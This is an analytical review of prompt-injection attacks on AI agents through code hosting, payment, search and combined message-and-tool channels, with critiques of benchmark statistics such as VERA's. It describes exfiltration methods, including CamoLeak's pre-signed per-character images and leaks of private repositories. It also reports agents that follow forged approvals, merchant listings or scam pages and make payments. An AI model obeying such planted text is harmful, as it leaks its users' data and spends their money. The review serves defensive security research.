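The defence had some advantages in this test that it would lack elsewhere. Its authors wrote the rules for the attacks in LivePI and do not claim that it protects against others. The test counted a held call as a stopped attack, though a busy owner might approve the call. The defence caused few interruptions in the test, but it may cause more for an office assistant, because one of the added rules holds calls that read or send email, which such an assistant makes all day. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban expect more interruptions where more of an agent's work involves sensitive resources.

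The second layer can help with group chat because it checks the proposed action, whatever role the request arrived in. But it has no rule about who is asking, so it will treat a wallet transfer requested by the owner and one requested by a stranger in the group alike. The person approving the requests has to find out who made each one.

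## How planted text arrives through code hosting, payment and search tools

An agent using code hosting, payment and search tools more often fetches strangers' text itself because its task requires it, whereas a stranger's email arrives unrequested. The agent has to read a proposed code change to review it, and has to read what sellers wrote about two products to compare them.

A search tool only reads, so planted text in a search result does harm through the agent's answer or another tool. A coding agent may be able to act directly, using its owner's passwords.

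### Code hosting

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request), submit a pull request or comment. The project's members control the code and the README file that introduces it. But agents also work with code other people have published, where a stranger may have written every file.

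An agent that fixes a bug might read the issue, the comments below it, the related code and some error messages. It often uses its owner's login, which may cover private repositories too. If it also installs packages (ready-made software), the attacker may not need to persuade the model of anything, as in LivePI's repository attacks.

### A public issue that exposed private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. In the demonstration, the user had a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private repositories. The attacker opened an issue containing the planted text on the public repository. The user then asked Claude Opus 4, running in Claude Desktop, to look at that repository's open issues.

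Claude read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public project, where anyone could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

The MCP server worked as designed and returned the issue exactly as GitHub had stored it. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub cannot fix the problem by changing the server. The weakness was that a single login gave the agent all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, in this case through the public repository.

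Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also suggests limiting each session to one repository, a rule its own product can enforce. That rule would have stopped this attack, but it would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. The attack depends on a user who has chosen "Always Allow" and stopped checking, which the researchers say many users do. A user who read each request might have noticed that the agent was asking for private files it didn't need to list the bugs in a Pacman game.

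### CamoLeak

In June 2025, a researcher at the company Legit Security found a way to steal private code through GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub's website. As in EchoLeak, the data left through images in the assistant's answer. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes these steps:

1. The attacker submitted a pull request with planted text in a hidden comment. GitHub offers hidden comments as an official feature, for notes that do not appear on the page. The project's owner got the usual notification, but it did not show the hidden text.
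2. Another user opened the pull request and asked Copilot to explain it. Copilot received the hidden text too, and it worked with that user's permissions, which included access to private repositories.
3. Copilot looked up the data the attacker wanted and spelled it out as a series of images in its answer.
4. The user's browser loaded the images, and the order of the requests revealed the data to the attacker.

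GitHub guarded against the last step by showing outside images only through its Camo service, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. A model cannot produce a valid signature, so it cannot make up a new image address containing stolen data. The researcher bypassed this by having GitHub sign one address per character in advance and including the whole set in the planted text. Copilot then only had to pick the addresses in the right order to spell out the stolen data. The images were single transparent pixels, so the user saw nothing odd.

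The researcher used the attack to read the description of an undisclosed security flaw in a private project and to search a user's code for a cloud-service key. Legit Security rates the severity of the flaw that allowed the attack at 9.6 out of 10. By 14 August, GitHub had fixed that flaw by turning off all images in Copilot Chat.

Turning off images stops data from leaking this way, but hidden text can still shape the answer. The researcher had also made Copilot recommend a malicious package to another user, an attack that needs no images.

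### Project files that arrive as instructions

Both cases involved text that anyone could post. In *Takedown*, a study of eight widely used coding agents, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also considered what happens when the attacker controls files in the project folder. They withheld the agents' names while the vendors dealt with the problems.

All eight agents read rule files from the project folder. Teams use these files to tell the agent how to behave, and the harness adds them to every request it sends to the model. If the user downloaded the project from a stranger, the stranger wrote the rules. Seven of the eight agents loaded the files without notifying the user.

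Text planted in a rule file resembles the group chat problem in OpenClaw, because the harness gives a stranger's text more authority than it gives a tool result. Lee and colleagues classify rule files as direct injection, even though the user is honest. Classified by channel, a rule file is closer to a tool description, since it is neither a user message nor the result of a tool call.

An attacker who controls only one file has fewer options, but a single file may be enough. It could be part of a third-party module included in an otherwise trustworthy project. The agent may open the file with a reading tool, or the harness may add its contents to the context when the user views it.

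Lee and colleagues combined these entry points with weaknesses in the agents' tools and approval systems. Without user approval, they ran commands of their choice in five of the eight agents and could take data from anywhere on the user's machine in four. These figures count agents with at least one working attack, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed.

### When a stranger's comment starts the agent

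In the GitHub MCP case the owner's request started the agent, and in CamoLeak another user's question did, so the attacker had to wait for someone to ask. But a company can set an agent to run automatically whenever somebody opens an issue or submits a pull request, to sort bug reports, review code or repair a failed build. The attacker then decides when the agent runs, and can try again by opening another issue.

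The threat model depends on how the harness builds the prompt. If the company wrote a fixed request, such as "review this pull request for bugs", and the agent fetches the stranger's text with a tool, then the attacker doesn't control the user message. This is the honest-user setting with an attacker who chooses the timing.

Other harnesses let people address the agent in a comment, which becomes the user message. If they accept comments from anyone, a stranger can write both the user message and the code the agent then reads, without breaking into an account or tampering with a service. This is the multi-channel setting if planted content counts as an altered tool result.

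During an automatic run, there is also usually nobody watching who can refuse a tool call, so the company has to decide in advance what the agent may do. A build agent may hold the credentials for publishing the company's software, and a successful attack could then reach everyone who installs that software.

GitHub records which account posted each comment, so the harness can ignore requests from people outside the project. Choi and colleagues fooled three coding agents with a forged maintainer comment, so the harness has to take the name from GitHub's record and not from the comment's text. Even then, an agent that reviews strangers' pull requests still has to read them.

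### Text inside a payment record

Outsiders can write several parts of a payment record. The payer fills in the reference line, or memo; a merchant chooses its trading name and describes the goods; and a supplier writes the invoice. Someone who knew the company's account number could send it one cent with a message in the reference line, and the office assistant would read the message the next time it checked the month's payments.

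A reference line has room for only a few words. The 2026 tests described below concern a roomier field, the product description, in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google introduced AP2 in 2025 for agents that shop and pay on a person's behalf. It creates digitally signed records, called mandates, of what the user has authorised. When the user is present, a purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The shopping agent asks merchants for products and receives listings that the merchants have written.
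2. It assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the order.
3. It retrieves the user's payment methods and selects one.
4. The user sees the purchase on a trusted screen and approves it, which produces the signed mandates.
5. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates and complete the payment.

Planted text in a listing can influence the agent before the user approves anything. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Mandate* that valid signatures alone cannot ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. They studied version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, which also allows purchases while the user is away, within limits the user signed beforehand. They listed 48 threats and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. They demonstrated those eight on their own testbed because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed.

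In its specification for AP2, Google accepts that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. It relies on limits in the mandates, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payees, to contain the damage. But Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves those limits blank. When they are blank, AP2's software finds no violation.

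Louck and colleagues then tested what a dishonest merchant could do to an honest user by writing in a product listing. In September 2026, they reported these success rates on the small Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

| What the merchant's text did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | 90% |
| Told the agent to change the cart, so that it no longer matched what the user had seen | 56% |
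| Made a factual claim that favoured a more expensive product | 73.3% |

The factual claim was about a product's stock or its relation to other products and contained no instruction. It worked on all 17 Google models in the study, at varying rates, and on Google's consumer assistant. Louck and colleagues also tested two models from other companies, and on one of them it worked only 1.2% of the time. Some training evidently helps, but a company buying a model can't easily check whether the model has had it.

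This attack resembles ordinary sales talk. If the cheaper shoes really have sold out, the agent is right to choose another pair, but if they haven't, the merchant is deceiving the agent much as it might deceive a person. The listing alone doesn't show whether the shoes have sold out. The merchant's cart matches the listing, so no check of those records will reveal a false claim.

Louck and colleagues built a defence that compares the cart with the listing and ties each payment lookup to the current user. It blocked the attacks that used instructions, with no false alarms. It can address the factual claim only by asking the user to confirm spending they had not authorised, or by relying on a budget the user set in advance.

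*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) showed an AP2 shopping agent leaking payment details, but the attacker was the user, which places the attack in the single-channel setting. Louck and colleagues later gave the same goal to a merchant, so their attack belongs to the honest-user setting. A success rate measured in one setting is weak evidence about the other. The earlier test was also small, with ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes.

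### Text elsewhere that leads to a payment

Planted text can cause a payment without appearing in a payment record. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a scam aimed at coding agents. The scammers made a web page for a fake Python package and filled it with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches. Hidden text on the page presented a $3 licence fee, payable by card or cryptocurrency, as the way to fix an error.

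The page showed people the same payment options, so it could cheat a careless programmer as well as an agent. The scammers also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites, so an agent could reach the text through those links too.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments without a spending limit, then tested it on the page with 26 models. The test ran in a sandbox with no real money. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows only that the page could work on an agent with those permissions, though Zscaler calls it real-world impact. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes.

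In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published twelve examples of planted text from live websites. Four were written to make an agent spend money by buying a subscription, donating through a payment link, ordering running shoes or sending $5,000 through PayPal. The running-shoe site is also on Zscaler's list, so the two reports partly describe the same operation. Unit 42 did not report that any agent had paid.

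The evidence on payments is thin, consisting of tests on sample agents and sandboxes, and real pages that nobody has tied to a loss. Agents may also be somewhat harder to fool where money is involved, since Chen and colleagues measured lower attack success rates in finance. But a three-dollar payment might never prompt anyone to investigate.

### Search

An attacker can plant text in their own web page or in a comment, review or job advertisement on someone else's site. The text reaches the model only if the search tool returns that page and passes on the part containing the text. Some tools return only a title and a short extract, while others return all the text, including text the page hides from people, or the underlying code.

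An attacker may simply want to change what the agent tells the user. Zscaler found a fake copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden instructions for models to rank it first and treat it as the official site. A user who trusted an agent's recommendation of the fake site might log in to it.

Zscaler asked the same 26 models which DeBank pages they would trust. None of the models accepted the fake when the real site was among the pages. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources but without the real address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. An attacker who controls one result is therefore less likely to succeed if the agent also reads a reliable one. This protection depends on the search tool finding the real site, and the scammers had packed their page with keywords to outrank it.

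### How much planted text is on the web

In April 2026, Google published a study of planted text in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of planted text, used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place, and checked the remainder by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection.

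The genuine cases included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. One site contained text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were attempts to steal data, and some contained commands to delete files on the user's machine. Google considered these attacks simple and unlikely to succeed, and found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published.

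Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of cases, so it is hard to know how much the increase matters. The archive also leaves out most social media.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The true number is higher, because the search could find only known wordings and missed most other languages.

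Site operators had written 81% of these instructions. Another 18% were in material such as job postings and marketplace listings, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts. Instructions planted by outsiders on someone else's website were thus a small share of those the study found, although Common Crawl covers few of the places where people post most.

Khodayari and colleagues added more cases from two services that scan internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. They sorted these by apparent purpose, and some had more than one:

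| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of the people who planted these instructions seem to be defending their sites against automated copying. The most common wording, with 3,504 instances, is just a request for random numbers. About half of all the instructions were in the headers that a server sends before the page, so an agent that receives only the page's text would never see them.

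An average over the whole web is also a poor estimate of the risk in a particular search. It is too low when scammers have pushed a page to the top of the results for a question that agents often ask. It is probably too high for a search that leads mainly to well-known sites, since planted text was rarer on the most popular domains.

### How often the text found on the web works

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different planted instructions from those they had found. They presented the page containing each one in four formats and had 13 models summarise it, for 5,200 runs in all. Models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 0.6% for closed models, such as GPT, and 4.2% for small open ones.

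Models followed the hidden instruction more often when they received the page as plain text (3.9% of the time) than as HTML (1.1%). The HTML contains the styling that makes the passage invisible, which may help the model recognize the attack, whereas in plain text the passage looks like any other. But about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error because the page was too long for the model's context, so some of the apparent resistance came from runs that didn't finish.

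In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. Manus similarly warned its user about an email after running the code in it.

These rates are far below those in the Gray Swan competition for some models, but the attacks were also far cruder. They weren't tuned to a model or a task, and many asked for something silly. The models also had no tools, so the test measured only whether a summary went wrong, not whether an agent would have paid or deleted anything. The low rates reflect the attacks on the web in late 2025, and a capable attacker could do better.

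### Agents with many integrations

In both the attacks on GitHub and the payment scam, the agent read a stranger's text in one place and acted in another. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested this with 24 simulated workplace services, including GitHub, Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, but no payment or search services. The user was always honest, and the attacker could write only to content that the agent would read.

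The 215 scenarios avoid blatant commands and exploit gaps in the user's request. In one example, the user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account owner. A note in the record says that summaries for this customer now go to a different address, which belongs to the attacker. The user never gave an address, so the agent has to find one, and the note supplies one.

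In June 2026, Dingeto and Leeney reported attack success rates, including partial successes, from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. The other six models were at 64% or more. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks and could revise each one up to four times after seeing why it had failed.

These rates are upper bounds, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack had already worked at least partly on Haiku. In 92 of the scenarios, the attacker wanted the agent to repeat a malicious link in its reply, and the user would still have to click on it.

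Dingeto and Leeney also measured, on a sample of 96 scenarios, how much an adaptive attacker gains. Repeating an attack raised the success rate by 13.6 points over a single try, and revising it between tries added another 8.3 points. The gain from revising is uncertain (95% confidence interval −4 to +21), so most of the benefit may have come from repetition alone.

Clear limits in the user's request made attacks much less likely to succeed. When the user told the agent to update only a task's description, attacks that tried to change its other fields succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model. Naming an email's recipient also leaves fewer details for an attacker to supply, though few people will think to specify every detail an attacker could exploit.

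The paper breaks down attack success rates by service only for OpenAI's and Google's models. Gemini 3 Flash's rates for individual services are too low to match its overall rate, probably because they date from before Dingeto and Leeney reran a batch of failed attacks. On the other five models, attacks succeeded 78–100% of the time through GitHub, 60–100% through Slack and 25–100% through Gmail. Each service had only nine to twelve scenarios, so the order of the services could easily change in a larger test.

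### The five tool families

The rates in this table come from tests with different attacks, models and definitions of success, so readers cannot use them to rank the tools by danger.

| Tool | Who can write | What the agent reads | What an attack can do | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Subject, body, quoted messages, attachments | Leak messages and files, send or delete email, falsify a summary | EchoLeak, a working attack on a real product (2025); LivePI, 23 of 250 attacks on five models (May 2026) |
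| Group chat | Any member | Posts, display names, shared contacts and locations | Anything the harness lets a member request | LivePI, 75 of 75 attacks on five models, all through one harness (May 2026) |
| Code hosting | Anyone with an account, on a public project; the author, in downloaded code | Issues, pull requests, hidden comments, code, rule files | Leak private code, run commands, alter software | Demonstrations by Invariant Labs and Legit Security (2025); Lee and colleagues, commands run in five of eight agents (2025) |
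| Payment | Payers, merchants, suppliers | Reference lines, product listings, invoices | Overspend, pay a scammer, reveal payment methods | Louck and colleagues, 56–90% on Gemini Flash-Lite models (September 2026); Zscaler, four of 26 models paid a scam page in a sandbox (July 2026) |
| Search | Anyone who can publish a page or post on one | Titles, extracts, page text, hidden text, metadata | Bias the answer, or misuse the agent's other tools | Khodayari and colleagues, planted text on one page in 124,000, followed in 1.6% of summaries by 13 models (April 2026) |

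## An adversary who controls both the messages and the tool results

In the multi-channel setting, the adversary writes the messages to the agent and also part of what its tools return. Suppose an employee wants the office assistant to pay a new supplier without approval. If the employee only types the request, the assistant can search for an approval and find none. But if the employee first emails the company from a private address and includes a forged note in which the finance director approves the payment, the assistant will find that note when it searches the mailbox.

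Genuine tool results help an agent catch a lying user, and an honest request helps it judge a strange email. An adversary who controls both channels can undermine both checks. Feng and colleagues found that controlling both raised the attack success rate by an average of only 3.3 percentage points over the single-channel setting, but their attacker already succeeded nine times in ten with messages alone, which left little room for a larger gain.

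### Four ways to alter a tool result

Feng and colleagues write the tampering as an operator $\mathcal{I}_{i,j}$, which takes the true result of a tool call and produces the result the agent observes:

$$\tilde f_{i,j} = \mathcal{I}_{i,j}(f_{i,j}).$$

For each call, the operator works in one of four modes:

| Mode | What the agent observes | Access this takes in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The true result | None |
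| Prefix | The attacker's text, then the true result | Permission to add something the tool lists first, such as a new email in an inbox sorted by date |
| Append | The true result, then the attacker's text | Permission to add something the tool lists last, such as a comment at the end of a discussion |
| Override | The attacker's text only | Control of the whole source |

An attacker who sends an email only adds a message to the search results, and usually can't choose between prefix and append because the tool decides the order. Neither mode exactly matches text that lands in the middle of a result, such as the reference line of one payment in a month's list.

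The access an attacker needs to override a tool's result depends on the tool. The owner of a web page already controls all of its content. Replacing a payment record is much harder, because the attacker would have to take over the payment service, the MCP server in front of it or the connection between them. *Evo-Attacker* (2026) models an attacker with this kind of access, who reads every tool request one agent makes, along with the raw result, and can replace that result. To avoid detection, the attacker can alter only a limited number of results. Someone who has broken into a payment service may have easier ways to steal money than deceiving an agent.

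Overriding tool results also lets an attacker hide evidence of the attack. If the employee can only add an email, the assistant can still query the company's approval system and find no record of the payment. That check fails if the employee also controls the system's responses. The employee could even report a completed payment as failed, so that the assistant pays twice.

Feng and colleagues do not break down their success rates by mode, so the rates may combine attacks that needed only an email with attacks that needed a compromised bank.

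### Who holds both channels

Customer service is probably the most common case. A customer who chats with a shop's agent may also have written delivery notes, uploaded documents and sent earlier emails that the agent can look up. A seller on an online marketplace can message the support agent and also write the product listings it reads. On a code-hosting site, a stranger may be able to instruct an agent in a comment and also submit the code it will review. These people can add text to tool results, but they can rarely replace someone else's records.

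An outsider can also supply both the user message and the tool results when an agent handles incoming email. *MATRA* (2026), a risk analysis of an OpenClaw deployment, considers a malicious customer who emails such an agent to obtain other customers' records. If the harness treats each incoming email as a request, the customer's email becomes the user message, and any attachment the agent opens becomes a tool result. Limiting whom the agent can email and cleaning the links in its replies would make it harder to leak the records, but the analysis still rates the risk of manipulation as high because reading customers' emails is the agent's job.

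A malicious link can also give an outsider both channels, as in the Reprompt attack on Copilot.

### How one channel helps the other

An adversary who controls both the messages and the tool results can plant a record that supports a lie told in the chat. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a retail agent against simulated customers who could only send messages. They made false claims, such as that another agent had already approved a request or that the shop's records were out of date. The tools and database were not compromised, so the agent could use them to check these claims. A customer who could also write to the case notes could plant a false record of the approval there, and the agent's check would then appear to confirm the claim.

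The adversary can also use the messages to direct the agent to the planted text. A stranger who emails the office assistant has to hope that someone asks a question that makes it open the email. The employee can ask for that email by its subject line, and can even tell the assistant to follow the instructions in it. An assistant that complies is doing what its user asked, not mistaking data for instructions, so a filter for unauthorised commands has less evidence of an attack.

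An attacker can also split an attack between the channels so that each part looks harmless. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, calls this fragmentation. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested such an attack on a system where one agent divides a user's request among specialist agents. The attacker wrote the request, including a trigger phrase, and hid a template in one specialist's prompt. The attack was designed to work only when the trigger reached that specialist.

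Arif and colleagues ran each attack with neither part, the trigger alone, the template alone, and both. On three small open models, the two parts together succeeded 23–33% of the time on average before tuning and 60–65% after. The template alone was less harmless than intended, succeeding in 40–50% of runs in some of the tuned configurations. The researchers counted a run as successful if a special marker appeared in the specialist's output, which falls short of actual harm. They also altered another agent's prompt rather than a tool result, though the specialist's answer reaches the first agent in much the same way as a tool result would.

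An attacker who controls the chat can also read the agent's reply, send a better email and ask again. If the aim is to steal information, the reply can contain it, so the attacker doesn't need an image link or an outgoing email.

Planting text in both channels gives the agent more chances to notice that something is wrong. An adversary who can tell a convincing lie in the messages might do better to leave the tool results alone.

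*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) provides early support for the view that combining attacks usually helps. It tested agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet against a hostile user, a hostile product catalogue and both at once, and reports that attacks often reinforced each other. But the hostile user wanted unauthorised compensation or upgrades, while the hostile catalogue was designed to extract the user's personal details. Because these two attackers have conflicting interests, the result is weak evidence about one adversary who coordinates both channels.

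### Attacks through a tool's description and its result

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses "two-channel prompt injection" for an attack through a tool's description and its result, rather than through messages and tool results. An honest user asks a coding agent to write a maze game and has connected an MCP tool that the attacker runs. The attacker uses the tool's description to persuade the agent to call the tool before doing anything else, then uses the result to instruct the agent to download and run a program.

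Xie and colleagues compared this two-part attack with one that put the same content entirely in the description. On an older release of the coding agent Cline running Claude Sonnet 4, the description-only attack failed in all ten attempts and the two-part attack succeeded in all ten. The comparison shows how much the result adds, but they did not test an attack that used only the result, so they could not measure how much the description adds.

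Repeat tests in 2026 used newer releases. The two-part attack failed in all ten attempts on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and again with Opus 4.7. On Cursor, it succeeded at most three times in ten with the newer models. It still worked every time on Cline, Windsurf and Trae with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Xie and colleagues mainly credit a change in the harness. Cursor and Claude Code no longer put full tool descriptions in the system prompt, so the model doesn't receive the text that would lead it to call the tool. Their results with Sonnet 4.5 support this explanation, because the attack succeeded seven times in ten on the old release of Claude Code and never on the new one. The model also matters, since on the new release of Cline the attack succeeded every time with Sonnet 4.5 and never with Sonnet 4.6.

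*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) also combines attacks through a malicious tool's description, inputs and results. It excludes changes to the user's messages because an outside attacker usually can't make them. In one of its attacks, the tool returns text written as if it came from the user, but the user's real messages are unaltered.

These attacks therefore belong to the honest-user setting, even though the attacker uses two channels. Keeping tool descriptions out of the prompt would protect a user who has connected a malicious tool, but it would not stop an employee who types a request and emails a forged approval, because the tool descriptions in that case are all genuine.

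Xie and colleagues' attacker does control the user's channel earlier, while using a private copy of the agent to prepare the attack. The attacker connects the malicious tool to this copy, types the requests and gets the agent to reveal its system prompt in one of the tool's inputs. The victim's copy has the same system prompt, so the attacker can tailor the later attack to that prompt. A company that worries only about outsiders may still want to know what its agent would reveal to someone who controls both channels.

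### How VERA tests an agent

Feng and colleagues compare the two settings with VERA, a test framework. They used a language model to compile the catalogue of 77 attack methods from about 800 research papers, along with lists of 124 risks and 30 kinds of environment. Combining entries from the three lists gave 39,078 possible goals, such as exposing a protected password through a code-hosting workflow. They built 1,600 of these into test scenarios.

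Each scenario has a goal, a starting state and a verifier. For an attempt to steal a password, the starting state might include an email that contains one. A language model writes the steps that create this state, and the system records them so that every run starts the same way.

Each scenario comes in a benign, a single-channel and a multi-channel variant.

The target agent runs in an isolated environment with 72 tool functions. These functions use five services that the testers host themselves: Mailpit for email, Gitea for code hosting, Blnk for payments, Databag for messaging and SearXNG for web search. No real accounts or money are at risk. The median run had 11 tool calls, and one run in twenty had more than 38.

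An AI "Control Agent" plays the attacker, with up to ten turns. In the multi-channel variant, it chooses both the next message $u_i$ and a set of rules $J_i$ for altering tool results:

$$(u_i, J_i) = \pi_{\text{ctrl}}(\sigma, c_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the scenario and $c_i$ is everything the attacker has learned so far. If the target hasn't fetched the result that the attacker planned to alter, the attacker can alter a different one.

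The attacker begins with a legitimate task and introduces the harmful request gradually. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested a related tactic by having the customer complete an unrelated honest task before the attack. This raised the agents' failure rate by about 17%, averaged over six models. This rate also counts runs in which the agent refused the harmful request but didn't complete a permitted request, so some of the increase may not come from successful attacks.

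VERA's verifiers check the final state of the environment first, then the record of tool calls if the state can't settle the question, and the agent's reply last. For example, a call to the payment tool shows that the agent tried to pay, but only the account balance shows whether the money moved. The verifiers rely on the reply only when the words themselves are the violation, such as when the agent reveals a password.

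The verifier runs only if the attacker reports success. This prevents an overconfident attacker from inflating the success rate, but an attack that succeeds without the attacker noticing counts as a failure.

A language model also wrote the verifiers. Each one is an ordinary program that always gives the same answer for the same evidence, but that answer can be wrong. *Veritas* (2026), a study of verifiers written by AI agents, found that their quality depended heavily on the harness. When the same model wrote them in different harnesses, quality scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 on one benchmark and from −0.04 to 0.39 on another. Feng and colleagues replaced verifiers that crashed but report no accuracy figure for those that ran.

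Whether an action is a violation also depends on what the user is entitled to see or do. For example, reading out a password to the owner of the mailbox is harmless. Feng and colleagues give each scenario a legitimate context but say little about how the agent could tell what its user is entitled to. If the scenarios leave this unclear, the agent may have reasonably obeyed its user in some of the attacks counted as successful.

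### The success rates

Feng and colleagues published these rates in July 2026. I added the last column, which compares the share of attacks that failed in each setting.

| Framework | Benign tasks completed | Single-channel attacks | Multi-channel attacks | Failed attacks, single to multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.1% | 95.2% | 93.1% | 4.8% to 6.9% |
| Codex | 69.1% | 91.1% | 95.8% | 8.9% to 4.2% |
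| OpenClaw | 58.0% | 82.8% | 89.1% | 17.2% to 10.9% |
| Hermes | 74.8% | 93.4% | 97.8% | 6.6% to 2.2% |
| Average | 70.5% | 90.6% | 93.9% | 9.4% to 6.1% |

Feng and colleagues call the average gain of 3.3 points modest and conclude that user messages are the main weakness. But with a single-channel rate of 90.6%, the largest possible gain was 9.4 points. The multi-channel attacker achieved about 35% of it:

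$$\frac{93.9 - 90.6}{100 - 90.6} = \frac{3.3}{9.4} \approx 0.35.$$

Access to tool results removed about a third of the remaining failures. It removed two thirds of them for Hermes and about half for Codex. OpenClaw had the largest gain in percentage points, 6.3, but that was only 37% of its remaining failures.

A test with a weaker attacker would show the effect of tool access more clearly. Testers could allow two turns instead of ten, or report the success rate after each turn. They could also run the multi-channel attack only on scenarios where the single-channel attacker had repeatedly failed, since any effect of tool access should be clearest there.

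The 35% doesn't show that the two channels supported each other, either. Suppose the attacker made two unrelated attempts, one through messages and one through planted text. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$p_{\text{both}} = 1 - (1 - p_u)(1 - p_t),$$

where $p_u$ is the success rate through messages and $p_t$ the rate through planted text. With $p_u = 90.6\%$, a $p_t$ of 35% is enough to give the observed 93.9%. Some agents follow planted text at least that often while working for an honest user. The average gain could therefore come from having a second way in, without any forged record backing up a lie.

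VERA's breakdowns by tool and type of risk can't settle this, because they appear to combine attacks with benign tasks. Their averages are around 84%, well below the attack rates above. A high figure for payment tools could mean that agents are easy to attack there, good at ordinary payment tasks, or both.

### More control cannot weaken the best attacker

Claude Code's rate fell from 95.2% to 93.1% when the attacker gained access to tool results. Feng and colleagues suggest that its safety filters are better at detecting injected text in tool results, so tampering caused extra refusals, but elsewhere they suggest that it examines both channels about equally.

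Whichever explanation is right, the fall can't mean that Claude Code is safer against an adversary who controls both channels and uses them well. That adversary can choose identity mode for every tool call, leave all the results alone and send the same messages as the single-channel attacker. If $\Pi_1$ is the set of strategies available in the single-channel setting and $\Pi_2$ the set in the multi-channel setting, then $\Pi_1$ is contained in $\Pi_2$, and

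$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_2} \Pr[\text{success} \mid \pi] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} \Pr[\text{success} \mid \pi].$$

Defining a multi-channel attack as one that alters at least one tool result would change little, because the attacker could append a blank line to one result and otherwise behave as before.

The inequality applies to the best strategy, whereas VERA measures one particular attacker, the Control Agent. The Control Agent may have planted text that made Claude Code suspicious when messages alone would have worked. If so, the result reflects the Control Agent's poor choice of strategy, and a better attacker would have tampered less.

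The fall might also be due to chance. Feng and colleagues do not give the number of runs for each framework. A fall of 2.1 points would be about 2.5 standard errors with 1,600 runs in each setting, which is unlikely to occur by chance, but about 1.3 standard errors with 400 runs.

A company that uses Claude Code should therefore treat 95.2% as a minimum for the multi-channel setting too, as long as the two sets of runs covered the same scenarios. With that correction, the average multi-channel rate rises to about 94.5%, and the gain from tool access rises to nearly four points. The true maximum could be higher, because tampering may have been needed in different scenarios from the ones where it backfired.

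### Crashed runs and benign tasks

A run in VERA counts as a successful attack only if it ends without an infrastructure failure, so a crash counts the same as the agent resisting the attack. Feng and colleagues say that OpenClaw had more of these failures, which partly explains its low attack success rates.

Crashes could also distort the comparison between settings. The paper doesn't report crash rates, but suppose 10% of OpenClaw's single-channel runs and 5% of its multi-channel runs crashed. The success rates among finished runs would then be 92.0% and 93.8%, and the gain would shrink from 6.3 points to 1.8.

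OpenClaw's overall rate is 70.3%, but its three separate rates average 76.6%, which raises another doubt about the runs. If the overall rate pools all the runs, more than half of them must have been benign tasks, rather than the one-third expected from three variants of each scenario. In that case, the single-channel and multi-channel runs may not have covered the same scenarios. Alternatively, the overall rate may include failed runs that the separate rates leave out.

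Feng and colleagues also argue that more capable agents are easier to attack, because the frameworks that completed more benign tasks also had higher attack success rates. The four frameworks do rank in the same order for benign tasks and single-channel attacks, but crashes lower both rates and would produce a similar pattern. The order changes in the multi-channel setting, where Claude Code drops from first to third.

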